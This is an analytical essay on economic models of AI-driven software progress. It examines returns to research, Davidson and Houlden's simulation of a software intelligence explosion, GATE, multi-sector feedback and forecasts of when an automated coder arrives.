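Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long. With $\beta = 1$ and $r = 1.2$, $\lambda$ is also 1.2, and each doubling takes $2^{-0.2} \approx 0.87$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next three take about 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. These times form an infinite geometric series that sums to 7.7 times the first, or just under four years. Taken literally, the model implies infinite efficiency by then, which is impossible, so the total is useful mainly as a measure of how sharply progress accelerates.

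The table compares several values of the exponents. The last two columns give times as multiples of the first doubling time.

| $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | $r$ | Each doubling relative to the last | All doublings together | Until the pace is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.15 | no limit | never |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit | never |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 14.9 | 13.4 |
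| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 1.01 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Two rows have $r = 1.2$, yet the total time in one is almost twice that in the other. Whether progress accelerates depends on $r$, but $r$ alone is not enough to calculate a date, because the speed of the acceleration depends on $\lambda - \beta$, which equals $\beta(r-1)$.

The last row uses values from Chan and colleagues. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly better software currently improves training efficiency, and find that the pace would be ten times higher after about 17 months, when a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But their $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $r$ stays the same, the tenfold increase takes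 23 months. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, as Cotra assumes, it takes 44 months.

Some modellers choose an even lower value. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, sets $\lambda$ to 0.4 and $\beta$ to 0.32 by default, which gives an $r$ of 1.25. In the equation above, all the doublings together would then take 18.5 times as long as the first. With the same $r$ but a $\beta$ of 1, they would take 6.3 times as long as the first.

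Some papers use $r$ for the exponent on $A$ in the equation for automated research, $1 + \lambda - \beta$, rather than for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. Both quantities have a threshold of one, and they are equal when $\beta = 1$, so the difference is easy to miss. With $\beta = 0.5$, a ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of only 1.1. Confusing them therefore gives the wrong pace, but it doesn't change whether the value is above or below the threshold.

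### Speed-up and self-sustaining acceleration

If AI doubles the pace of a company's research, the doubling time of its algorithmic efficiency might fall once, from eight months to four. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if the doubling time kept shrinking, for instance to 3.5 months and then to three, while the company's staff and computing power stayed the same.

In the Jones model, a one-time speed-up in research raises the growth rate of efficiency only temporarily. Suppose the human workforce keeps growing steadily and a new tool doubles the pace of research at every level of effort. Efficiency grows faster at first, but researchers reach the harder problems sooner, and the growth rate drifts back to its old value. In the long run, efficiency is $2^{1/\beta}$ times what it would have been without the tool. With $\beta = 1$, that is one doubling, so the tool brings later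 progress forward by eight months in this example.

A measured speed-up is therefore compatible with any value of $r$. A doubling time that has shrunk several times in a row is better evidence, but this could also happen because the company was buying chips and hiring people faster than before. Separating these causes requires data on how the inputs grew over the same period.

Full automation could bring a large one-time speed-up, because developers could suddenly run far more AI researchers than they have human ones. Eth and Davidson suggest, as a rough estimate, that the doubling time of software efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two months. They then calculate later doubling times starting from one month, ignoring duplicated effort ($\lambda = 1$). The next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days if $r = 3$, or 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if $r = 0.7$. Progress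 slows in the second case, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

In a more extreme example, Eth and Davidson calculate that a process with $r = 0.9$ and an initial doubling time of three days would produce 30 doublings in its first year. A process with $r = 1.2$ and an initial doubling time of six months produces just over two in its first year, although it is accelerating. Over a period that short, the size of the initial speed-up can matter much more than whether $r$ is above or below one.

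### Estimating r from past research

If software and labour have both grown exponentially, dividing software's growth rate by labour's gives an estimate of $r$. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use Stockfish, an open-source chess program with a detailed public record, to show how badly this method can go wrong. They converted Stockfish's gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing power, and measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day on its development platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an $r$ of 2.4.

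Erdil and colleagues then fitted the Jones model to the whole series, allowing for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network. This gave an $r$ of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is not far enough below one to rule out acceleration. The fitted exponents were 0.39 for $\lambda$ and 0.48 for $\beta$, which would make each doubling under full automation take about 6% longer than the last. This estimate of $r$ is better than the simple ratio, which can mislead when growth has not settled into a steady pattern and $\lambda$ is small, as it was here.

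Few other fields have such detailed records. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over four to 21 years. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They started with very broad assumptions about $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and updated them for each field using its single observation.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of $r$ | 90% interval |
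|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, lies wholly above one. The data for these solvers are also rough. An earlier comparison had found that algorithms contributed at least as much to progress as hardware did, so Erdil and colleagues gave algorithms the two-year doubling time traditionally associated with chips. The figure for reinforcement learning concerns how much data a system needs to learn, which is related to, but not the same as, how much computing power it needs.

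In computer vision, the field in the table closest to today's AI, the interval for $\lambda$ runs from 0.29 to 6.02. A single average growth rate constrains the ratio of the exponents to some extent, but constrains each exponent very little. This matters because the pace of the 17-month projection depends on the difference between the exponents.

Later estimates have not settled the matter. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues, who use these estimates, report that two of the three 90% intervals include 1.

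Eth and Davidson arrive at a higher range, about 1 to 4. They use the estimates from Erdil and colleagues, along with a study of algorithms in general, in which the typical family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, and comparing the two rates gives an $r$ of about 4, though they warn that this figure is especially doubtful. They also raise their estimates by up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measures don't capture.

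These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. Their upward direction is reasonable, since a measure that leaves out part of the progress makes $r$ too low. But people also had to produce the omitted progress, and if their number grew faster than the number already counted, the increase in $r$ would be smaller.

### Counting the effort and the progress

The estimate of $r$ depends on which researchers are counted. A count of chess-software researchers could include only the developers of the leading programs, or everyone who works on programs that play games. New fields start small, so a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one. If efficiency grows at 0.6 per year, labour growth of 0.6 gives an $r$ of 1, and labour growth of 0.3 gives an $r$ of 2. Ideas also come from outside the field, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns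 that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if software progress elsewhere produced the gains.

Head counts also omit the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth rates of all the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending, but the companies don't publish those shares. The choice of input can change $r$ considerably. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold. Dividing the growth rates gives an $r$ between 1.1 and 1.8. Measuring effort by the total supply of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold a year, gives an $r$ of 1.05. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace research compute, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the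 results inconclusive.

Measurements of progress vary too. The estimate for computer vision uses Epoch's doubling time of nine months. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. If labour grew at the same rate in both periods, OpenAI's slower rate of progress would lower the simple ratio from 1.45 to about 0.82, which is below the threshold.

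Even a long record may not show that research effort caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues estimate an $r$ of about 0.25 for the US economy between 1948 and 2014, using the number of researchers and total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used). The two series rose so closely together that the 67 annual observations are only about as informative for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$ as three independent ones. The data could not rule out a $\lambda$ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect. The evidence for an effect was stronger for Stockfish, but effort may also follow progress, since people prefer to work on projects that are going well.

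### Applying past values to automated research

All these estimates come from a period when people did the research and computing power was growing quickly. Some algorithms bring large gains only when training compute is high. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is one example, and its gains are relatively small when compute is low. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have fewer discoveries of this kind to make, so Chan and colleagues expect historical data to overstate $r$ in this respect.

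$\lambda$ might not stay the same if the workforce grew from thousands of people to millions of AI systems. Economists have mostly tested the Jones model on growth rates of a few percent a year. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and a larger workforce can't speed that up much. But AI systems might duplicate less work than people do, because copies can share their memories and databases directly. Gains in capability could also add more to research effort than the assumption $L = CA$ allows, if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one.

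AI may also help with only some of the work, which Cunningham and colleagues show could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose that training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI systems become extremely good at improving one of them. Cutting that process's compute to almost nothing nearly doubles overall efficiency, but the other process then uses almost all the remaining compute. Progress stalls unless AI can improve that one too. During the spurt, an observer who looked only at the shrinking doubling times could easily mistake it for a lasting acceleration.

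Eventually $r$ has to fall, because a fixed set of chips can't become more capable without limit. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations between birth and adulthood, compared with nearly $10^{26}$ for training the largest models in early 2025. If matching the brain were the limit, efficiency could still rise about 100-fold. If $\beta = 1$ and $r$ stayed at 1.2, progress would then be only 2.5 times as fast at the end as at the start. Eth and Davidson think the limit is probably much further away, since training runs are becoming larger and people are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible. With the same exponents, progress could become ten times as fast only if efficiency could rise 100,000-fold.

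## Simulations of software progress with computing power held fixed

If $r$ must eventually fall, a software intelligence explosion is limited in size. Its size and speed depend on how fast research goes once AI takes it over, how large $r$ is at that point, and how much software can still improve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assigns each of these a probability distribution and simulates progress with a company's computing power held constant. In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years do.

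### The starting point and the update rule

The simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can do all of its research. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems of equal ability replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They also assume that afterwards nobody pauses the work to check whether it is safe or legal, and that the company gets no more chips. The last assumption is conservative, since a real company would probably keep buying chips.

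Software then improves in doublings. A doubling is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. For every doubling, the program does four things:

1. It doubles the level of software.
2. It adds the current doubling time to the clock.
3. It multiplies the doubling time by $2^{p(1/r - 1)}$.
4. It lowers $r$ by $r_0/N$, where $r_0$ is the starting value and $N$ is the number of doublings between the starting point and the limit.

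The third step adds experiment compute as an input to the Jones model. The elasticity of software progress with respect to research labour is $p = \lambda\alpha$. Here $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort, and $\alpha$ is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute. Returns to research become $r = p/\beta$. With $p = 0.3$ and $r = 1.2$, the multiplier is 0.966, so the next doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last.

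The fourth step lowers $r$ in equal increments until it reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore starts to slow well before the limit, as soon as $r$ drops below one. Davidson and Houlden chose this straight-line decline for simplicity and say it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sharply early on if the big gains need huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

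Eth and Davidson's example of AI researchers writing papers has neither of these brakes. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, and the whole series finishes within eight months, which corresponds to $r = 1.71$ and $p = 1$. With the same $r$ but $p = 0.3$, each doubling would take 92% as long as the last, and the series would take two years. Adding a limit would also make the number of doublings finite.

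### A year of progress as a unit

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of total AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace. Effective compute grew roughly tenfold in each of those years, and they assume that training compute and software each contributed half of the progress. If training compute were held fixed, software would have to improve twice as fast as it did in that period to match the same overall pace.

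Davidson and Houlden also assume that software has recently doubled every three months, which is much faster than the published estimates for algorithms. Epoch estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three because more efficient training also gives the company a more capable model, which they treat as equivalent to about one further doubling of the number of copies.

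At four software doublings a year, and with software supplying half of progress, a year of total progress equals eight software doublings. Three years of progress takes 24 doublings, and ten years takes 80. (A footnote in the paper converts each year of distance to the limit into four doublings. If those were software doublings, even the furthest limit would be only 64 doublings away and no run could complete ten years of progress, although 18% of the published runs do. Eight doublings a year removes the contradiction.)

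About three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and another three between the model behind ChatGPT and o3. A simulated run starts from AI that already matches human researchers, so three more years' worth of similar progress would take it well past them. This assumes that each tenfold rise in effective compute keeps adding as much capability as it has in the past. The comparison also doesn't establish how quickly the time horizon would double, which depends on how the time horizon scales with effective compute.

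### Choosing the initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of how much the 900-fold rise in labour would speed up software progress. Five AI researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would speed up by a factor of between 2 and 20, with a geometric mean of 5. If software supplies half of progress and compute is held fixed, a factor of 5 overall implies a factor of 10 for software. When the researchers estimated separate sources of gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28.

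The background research for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, gives three more estimates of the speed-up. Researchers interviewed for it thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, and from this the forecasters derived a 21-fold speed-up. They also broke the gains down by source, and estimated a 5-fold speed-up for AI that writes code better than any person and a 417-fold speed-up for AI that is better than any person at research in general.

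The simulation's equation gives a speedup of about 15 times. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by $30^{0.3} \approx 2.8$, and thirty times the thinking speed multiplies it by $30^{0.5} \approx 5.5$. Speed has the larger effect because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Both exponents are assumptions already used in the simulation, so this calculation isn't an independent check.

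Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is lower than most of these estimates, because they expect weaker AI systems to have already made the easy improvements before full automation arrives. This correction is sensible, but its size is a guess, and the estimates themselves are mostly opinions about a workforce that no one has experience managing.

### Choosing the returns to research

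Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch's estimate that $r$ is about 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 to allow for more capable models and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines on which to find new algorithms. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of this value.

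The adjustment that doubles $r$ to account for capability matters most. It combines small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, with studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. Without it, and with every other adjustment kept in proportion, the median initial $r$ would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2. With equally wide bounds, only 27% of runs would begin with $r$ above one, instead of the 58% in the published simulation.

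In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden try to check the estimate by ignoring capability and counting only the compute needed to run models. They get an $r$ of 1 to 2 and conclude that $r$ is still fairly likely to be above one. But they don't apply the three downward adjustments there, which would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6 if they had the same proportional effect as before. So the case for an $r$ above one depends on putting a high value on having smarter AI researchers, not just more of them.

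The size of the final cut to $r$ also depends on how far away the limit is. Davidson and Houlden assume about ten orders of magnitude for this step. Six would bring $r$ down to about 0.85, and sixteen would leave it at about 1.4. A more distant limit should therefore go with a higher $r$, but the simulation draws the two independently. Linking them would put more runs at the extremes, where both inputs favour an explosion or neither does.

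### Choosing the distance to the limit

The estimate of the limit has two parts. The first compares AI training with human learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company trains its first fully automated researcher with $10^{28}$ operations, compared with about $10^{24}$ for a person's first 30 years. AI training would then be four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, which they widen to two to six orders of magnitude.

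The second part asks how much better than a human brain a learning system could be. Here they list possible improvements and guess the gain from each:

| Improvement over human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Less time spent on irrelevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on wiring and signals | 3 to 100 times |
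| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the most reasoning behind it. A brain has roughly $10^{14}$ connections but takes in only about $10^9$ data points in 30 years, counting one per second. Language models train best with around 20 data points per parameter. It is unknown whether the same rule applies to brains, but if it does, a well-trained system could match a person with four to five orders of magnitude less compute.

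The gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they lowered the upper bound to 10. Adding the first part gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at one order of magnitude a year. The simulation treats every value in that range as equally likely.

The last input, $p$, ranges from 0.15 to 0.6 with a median of 0.3. The median is the product of a $\lambda$ of 0.6 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the value of $\lambda$.

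### One run from beginning to end

Suppose a run draws the median of every input. The initial speed-up of 8 cuts the doubling time from three months to 11.4 days, and the limit is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings. The update rule then gives the following path.

| Doublings completed | Years of total progress | Time since the start | $r$ | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
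| 8 | 1 | 2.7 months | 1.09 | 9 days |
| 16 | 2 | 5.0 months | 0.98 | 9 days |
| 24 | 3 | 7.3 months | 0.87 | 10 days |
| 32 | 4 | 10.3 months | 0.76 | 14 days |
| 40 | 5 | 15 months | 0.65 | 27 days |
| 48 | 6 | 26 months | 0.55 | 79 days |
| 56 | 7 | 6 years | 0.44 | 14 months |

The pace peaks at the sixteenth doubling, after about five months, when it is only a third faster than at the start. This run counts as a software intelligence explosion because progress briefly accelerates without outside help, but nearly all of its speed comes from the initial eightfold speedup rather than the feedback loop that follows.

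The simulation produces 4.4 years of progress in its first year and 1.4 in its second. By the fiftieth doubling, software improves more slowly than before AI took over the research. The run never reaches its limit in practice, because the 71st doubling alone would take about 350 years. A doubling time of nine days, measured in the fifth month, would be accurate but almost useless for predicting progress in the third year.

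The unit matters here too. If software had supplied two thirds of recent progress instead of half, three years of progress would take only 18 doublings, and this run would complete them in 5.6 months. If software had supplied one third, three years would take 36 doublings and a little over 12 months, so the same run would narrowly fail the test of three years in one. (Both figures keep software's recent doubling time at three months.)

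### Results, and the inputs behind them

Across all the runs, Davidson and Houlden found the following chances:

| Total progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to trust at most one significant figure. Most of the simulation runs that fit three years of progress at the recent pace into twelve months also fit it into four, which means progress in those four months averages at least nine times the recent pace.

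To see why, start from the median run and move one input at a time to the ends of its range. The update rule gives these amounts of progress in the first year:

| Input | Range | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 6.7 years |
| Returns to research, $r$ | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 year | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| Distance to the limit | 6 to 16 years | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
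| Elasticity of labour, $p$ | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 years | 4.4 years | 4.5 years |

The starting value of $r$ makes by far the largest difference. At 0.4, the initial eightfold speed-up fades so quickly that the year brings no more progress than a recent year did. At 2, the year brings about nine and a half years' worth of progress. At 3.6, software reaches its limit in a little over eight months.

The limit on software progress matters little in the median run because $r$ falls below one long before software reaches it. In a run with $r = 3.6$, the limit almost entirely determines how much progress occurs in the year. A limit of 6 years of progress caps the total at 6, and a limit of 16 allows almost 16. The chance of ten years of progress in one year therefore depends mainly on the limit and $r$, while the chance of three years of progress in one year depends mainly on $r$ and the initial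 speed-up.

The runs behind the 57% overlap with the 58% in which $r$ starts above one, but the two groups are not the same, so the 57% is not the probability that progress accelerates. With $r = 0.8$ and an initial speed-up of 32, every doubling takes longer than the last, yet three years of progress fit into less than seven months. With $r = 1.2$ and an initial speed-up of 2, progress accelerates at first, but only 1.1 years of progress happen in the year.

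Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast as it has been unless AI research changes fundamentally. The simulation couldn't have shown otherwise, because even its furthest limit allows only 16 years' worth of progress at the past rate. They explain that 30 years' worth would need about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, and the conclusion depends on their reasons for ruling out gains that large.

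### Two variants

In one of two changes Davidson and Houlden made to the model, the company uses part of each improvement to shorten its training runs, so that training keeps up with the research. This hardly changed the results, partly because it softens slowdowns as well as accelerations.

The second change, which made more difference, has AI's contribution to research grow over five years instead of starting at full automation. The simulation begins earlier, when fewer of the easy improvements have been made, so Davidson and Houlden raised the median $r$ to 1.7 and moved the limit three years further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress rose to 32% for one year and 24% for four months. They regard both variants as consistent with their main conclusion, which is generous for the ten-years-in-one figure, since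 it nearly doubled. They attribute the rise to the new inputs rather than the gradual start, and Davidson later confirmed that a gradual start with unchanged inputs would make the explosion slower.

### Disputes over the inputs

Davidson and Houlden call their model extremely basic. It does not model how AI would improve software, whether by inventing algorithms or by generating training data. It also assumes smooth trends, so it leaves out the possibility that a new kind of AI learns far better, and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation. Including these possibilities would make both very fast and very slow progress more likely.

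The limit drew the sharpest outside criticism. One critic asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or three million, when known physics hardly constrains the number. Davidson agreed that this estimate had especially little support, since it is a catch-all for improvements nobody has thought of. He got such figures by asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and he accepted that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range.

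Doubts about the limit on gains beyond human learning mainly affect the most extreme forecasts. In a further test, raising the upper bound from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude hardly changed the headline 60% chance of three years of progress in one year. The chances of ten years of progress rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

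History offers some grounds for caution about large gains. Davidson and Houlden point out that the biggest well-documented improvement in training efficiency, for models at the level of GPT-2, was about two orders of magnitude over three years. But another critic noticed that this measures how cheaply developers can reproduce an old capability, which must hit a floor eventually. The simulation is about how much more capability the same compute can buy. Davidson conceded that this weakened the argument. (The critic also mentioned that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, though that is one of the most favourable examples anyone could pick.)

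A broader complaint was that a 40-page paper with equations and a Monte Carlo simulation looks better supported than it is, and that readers in a hurry might take the 60% as a measurement. Davidson replied that the model is four lines of code and that most of the paper is about estimating the inputs. Writing the assumptions down lets other people change them, and he thought dropping the simulation would have made the predictions worse. He did remove the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecasts.

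Davidson has the stronger argument about method, because someone who has guessed the inputs will work out their consequences more reliably with a computer than by intuition. But the critic is right about the numbers. The 57% is the share of runs that pass a test when the inputs come from ranges that two people chose, and two other reasonable people could have chosen ranges that gave 30% or 80%.

The model also has to include an estimate of how much AI researchers better than any human would contribute. It converts their extra ability into an equivalent number of extra copies, using evidence about differences between people. One objection is that perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could do in a month what a much more intelligent one could. Davidson answered that the simulation assumes each further gain in ability helps as much as the last, at every level of ability. This assumption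 doesn't require that many ordinary researchers could match a much more intelligent one, but there is no evidence for it above the human range.

He calculated that, under his median inputs, ten times the effective training compute would make research four times as fast. A separate calculation, based on researchers' estimates of how much more productive the best researchers are, gave a factor of only 2.2. He said he might have given too much weight to gains in ability. If so, $r$ is too high, and the results are more sensitive to $r$ than to any other input.

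Another objection concerns data, which the model counts as part of software. Much recent progress came from training on text that already existed on the internet, and more research labour won't find another source like it. Davidson called this one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. AI systems would have to produce new data themselves, for example by building practice environments or recording their own work. He also thought this data might be better than internet text, which is poorly suited to teaching the skills that research needs. The simulation has no separate input for either possibility.

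Ho and Whitfill conclude that the best next step is to run targeted experiments rather than keep reworking the historical data. The sensitivity of these results suggests starting with $r$, because narrowing its range would change both the three-year and ten-year figures, whereas a better estimate of the limit would mainly change the ten-year figure.

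## Simulations in which computing power also grows

Davidson and Houlden gave their simulated company no new chips after full automation. But more capable AI could help a real company get more chips, both by earning the revenue to buy them and by helping engineers design and make them. In a model that includes these effects, progress can accelerate even if the returns to software research are below one. It can also slow down if companies can no longer increase their spending on chips as fast as they have so far.

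### Chips paid for out of economic output

Much of this work goes back to Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. In his model, effective compute determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. As that share rises, AI adds to economic output and to research on chips and algorithms, which in turn raises effective compute. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

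*GATE*, which Epoch AI released in 2025, puts the same loop inside a model of the whole economy, in which AI can automate tasks in any industry, not only in AI research. Training AI with more effective compute widens the range of tasks it can do, and the rest of the computing power runs AI workers on those tasks.

Most forecasters use a separate projection of spending on chips, but *GATE* calculates how to divide the economy's output between consumption and investment, including investment in chips and research. If AI workers are productive, more investment pays off, and the stock of chips grows faster. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make a sudden increase in investment expensive. Without them, the best plan could be to build an enormous stock of chips almost at once.

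How much the extra chips add depends on the tasks that AI still can't do. Suppose that making anything takes equal amounts of work on a hundred tasks, and AI does 50 of them at no cost. The people who used to do those 50 can move to the others, so output at most doubles. If AI does 90 of the tasks, output can rise tenfold, and if it does 99, a hundredfold. When tasks depend on one another this closely, most of the growth comes near the end of automation. (Real industries can often make do with less of an expensive input, which would spread the growth out more.)

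*GATE* projects investment, automation and economic growth over time. Epoch published it as an interactive tool, so users can change the assumptions and policies and rerun it. It therefore has no single headline date, and a growth rate taken from it means little without the settings that produced it.

### Several fields that improve one another

Better chips let a company run more AI researchers, which can improve software, and better software can help engineers design chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out when such loops make growth accelerate. Their model has several research sectors, and each can make research in the others more productive. They collect the strengths of these effects in a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds one.

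A simple example with two fields shows what the eigenvalue measures. Extend the Jones model so that progress in each field also raises research effort in the other, and write $g_i$ for the growth rate of technology in field $i$. Then

$$\frac{1}{g_i}\frac{dg_i}{dt} = \beta_i\Big(\sum_j M_{ij}\,g_j - g_i\Big)$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ is the growth in field $i$ that 1% growth in field $j$ can sustain. If the total that a field receives is larger than its present growth rate, the bracket is positive and the field speeds up. Take software as field 1 and hardware as field 2, with

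$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The numbers on the diagonal are each field's own returns to research, $r$. Both are below one, so neither field can accelerate alone. With $\beta = 1$, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.23 times as long as the last if hardware is held fixed, and each doubling of hardware performance takes 1.32 times as long as the last if software is held fixed.

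When both improve, with software growing at 10% a year and hardware at 8%, they can support software growth of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 8 = 11\%$ and hardware growth of $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 8 = 8.8\%$. Each figure is 1.1 times the present rate, so both fields speed up. This factor is the dominant eigenvalue. Each doubling of software now takes 6 to 7% less time than the one before.

Two fields that cannot accelerate alone will accelerate together if the product of their cross-effects is larger than the product of their shortfalls from one. Here $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$, which is more than $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. Halving both cross-effects reduces the first product to 0.05 and the eigenvalue to 0.88, and the acceleration disappears. If either cross-effect is zero, the other makes no difference, however large it is. So even if better chips help software research a great deal, the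 two fields accelerate together only if better software also helps people make better chips.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Suppose that, in the weaker version of the example, 1% growth in either field increases output enough to finance another 0.1% of growth in each. Adding 0.1 to all four entries raises the eigenvalue from 0.88 to 1.08, so growth accelerates again.

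An estimate of $r = 0.7$ for software therefore no longer rules out acceleration in the economy as a whole. Recent doubling times can also mislead. If software in the original example grows at 10% a year and hardware at 1%, software has support for only 7.5% growth and slows down, while hardware has support for 4.6% and speeds up. Software's doubling time lengthens for a while, even though the two fields together are heading for an explosion.

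Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI fully automated software research and did 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reached a singularity within six years, meaning a date at which the equations give infinite growth, as in the accelerating cases of the Jones model. They found that this result holds despite bottlenecks, which are tasks that hold back the rest, as long as automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough.

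The eigenvalue condition is mathematically sound, but applying it requires an estimate for every link between sectors, and the evidence is weak even for software's own $r$. The six-year figure depends on many such estimates, so it is a poor basis for predicting a date, though it is a good reason to measure the links.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* applies the same mathematics to a group of AI developers in which an advance at one improves the tools available to the others. Each entry of the matrix is the strength with which one developer's progress helps another, divided by how hard further progress is for the developer receiving the help. Small gains can then build on one another across the industry even if no developer could sustain them alone. The time an idea takes to spread affects how fast the gains build up, but not whether they can. If ideas and tools spread easily,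 measuring the feedback loop inside a single company could understate its strength across the industry.

### From the time horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's model covers less of the economy than *GATE* but describes AI companies in much more detail. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive. An automated coder is an AI system so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

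The original version, from December 2025, used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The forecasters estimated how the horizon rises with effective compute, decided how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and calculated the corresponding effective compute. The program then simulated the growth of effective compute, as companies added chips and researchers and got more help from AI, until it reached that level. The predicted date of an automated coder therefore depended on both the trend in horizons and how fast effective compute would grow.

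By a rough calculation, assuming that doublings speed up can bring the projected arrival of an automated coder forward by more than a year. The best public models of early 2026 had an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, that is 10.4 doublings away. With a doubling every 4.25 months, the automated coder arrives in autumn 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in mid-2028.

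The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed inputs of this kind, shortening the horizon's doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, also lowered the horizon he required for the automated coder from three years to one, which by itself removes 1.6 doublings, or nearly seven months. His median date for the coder's arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

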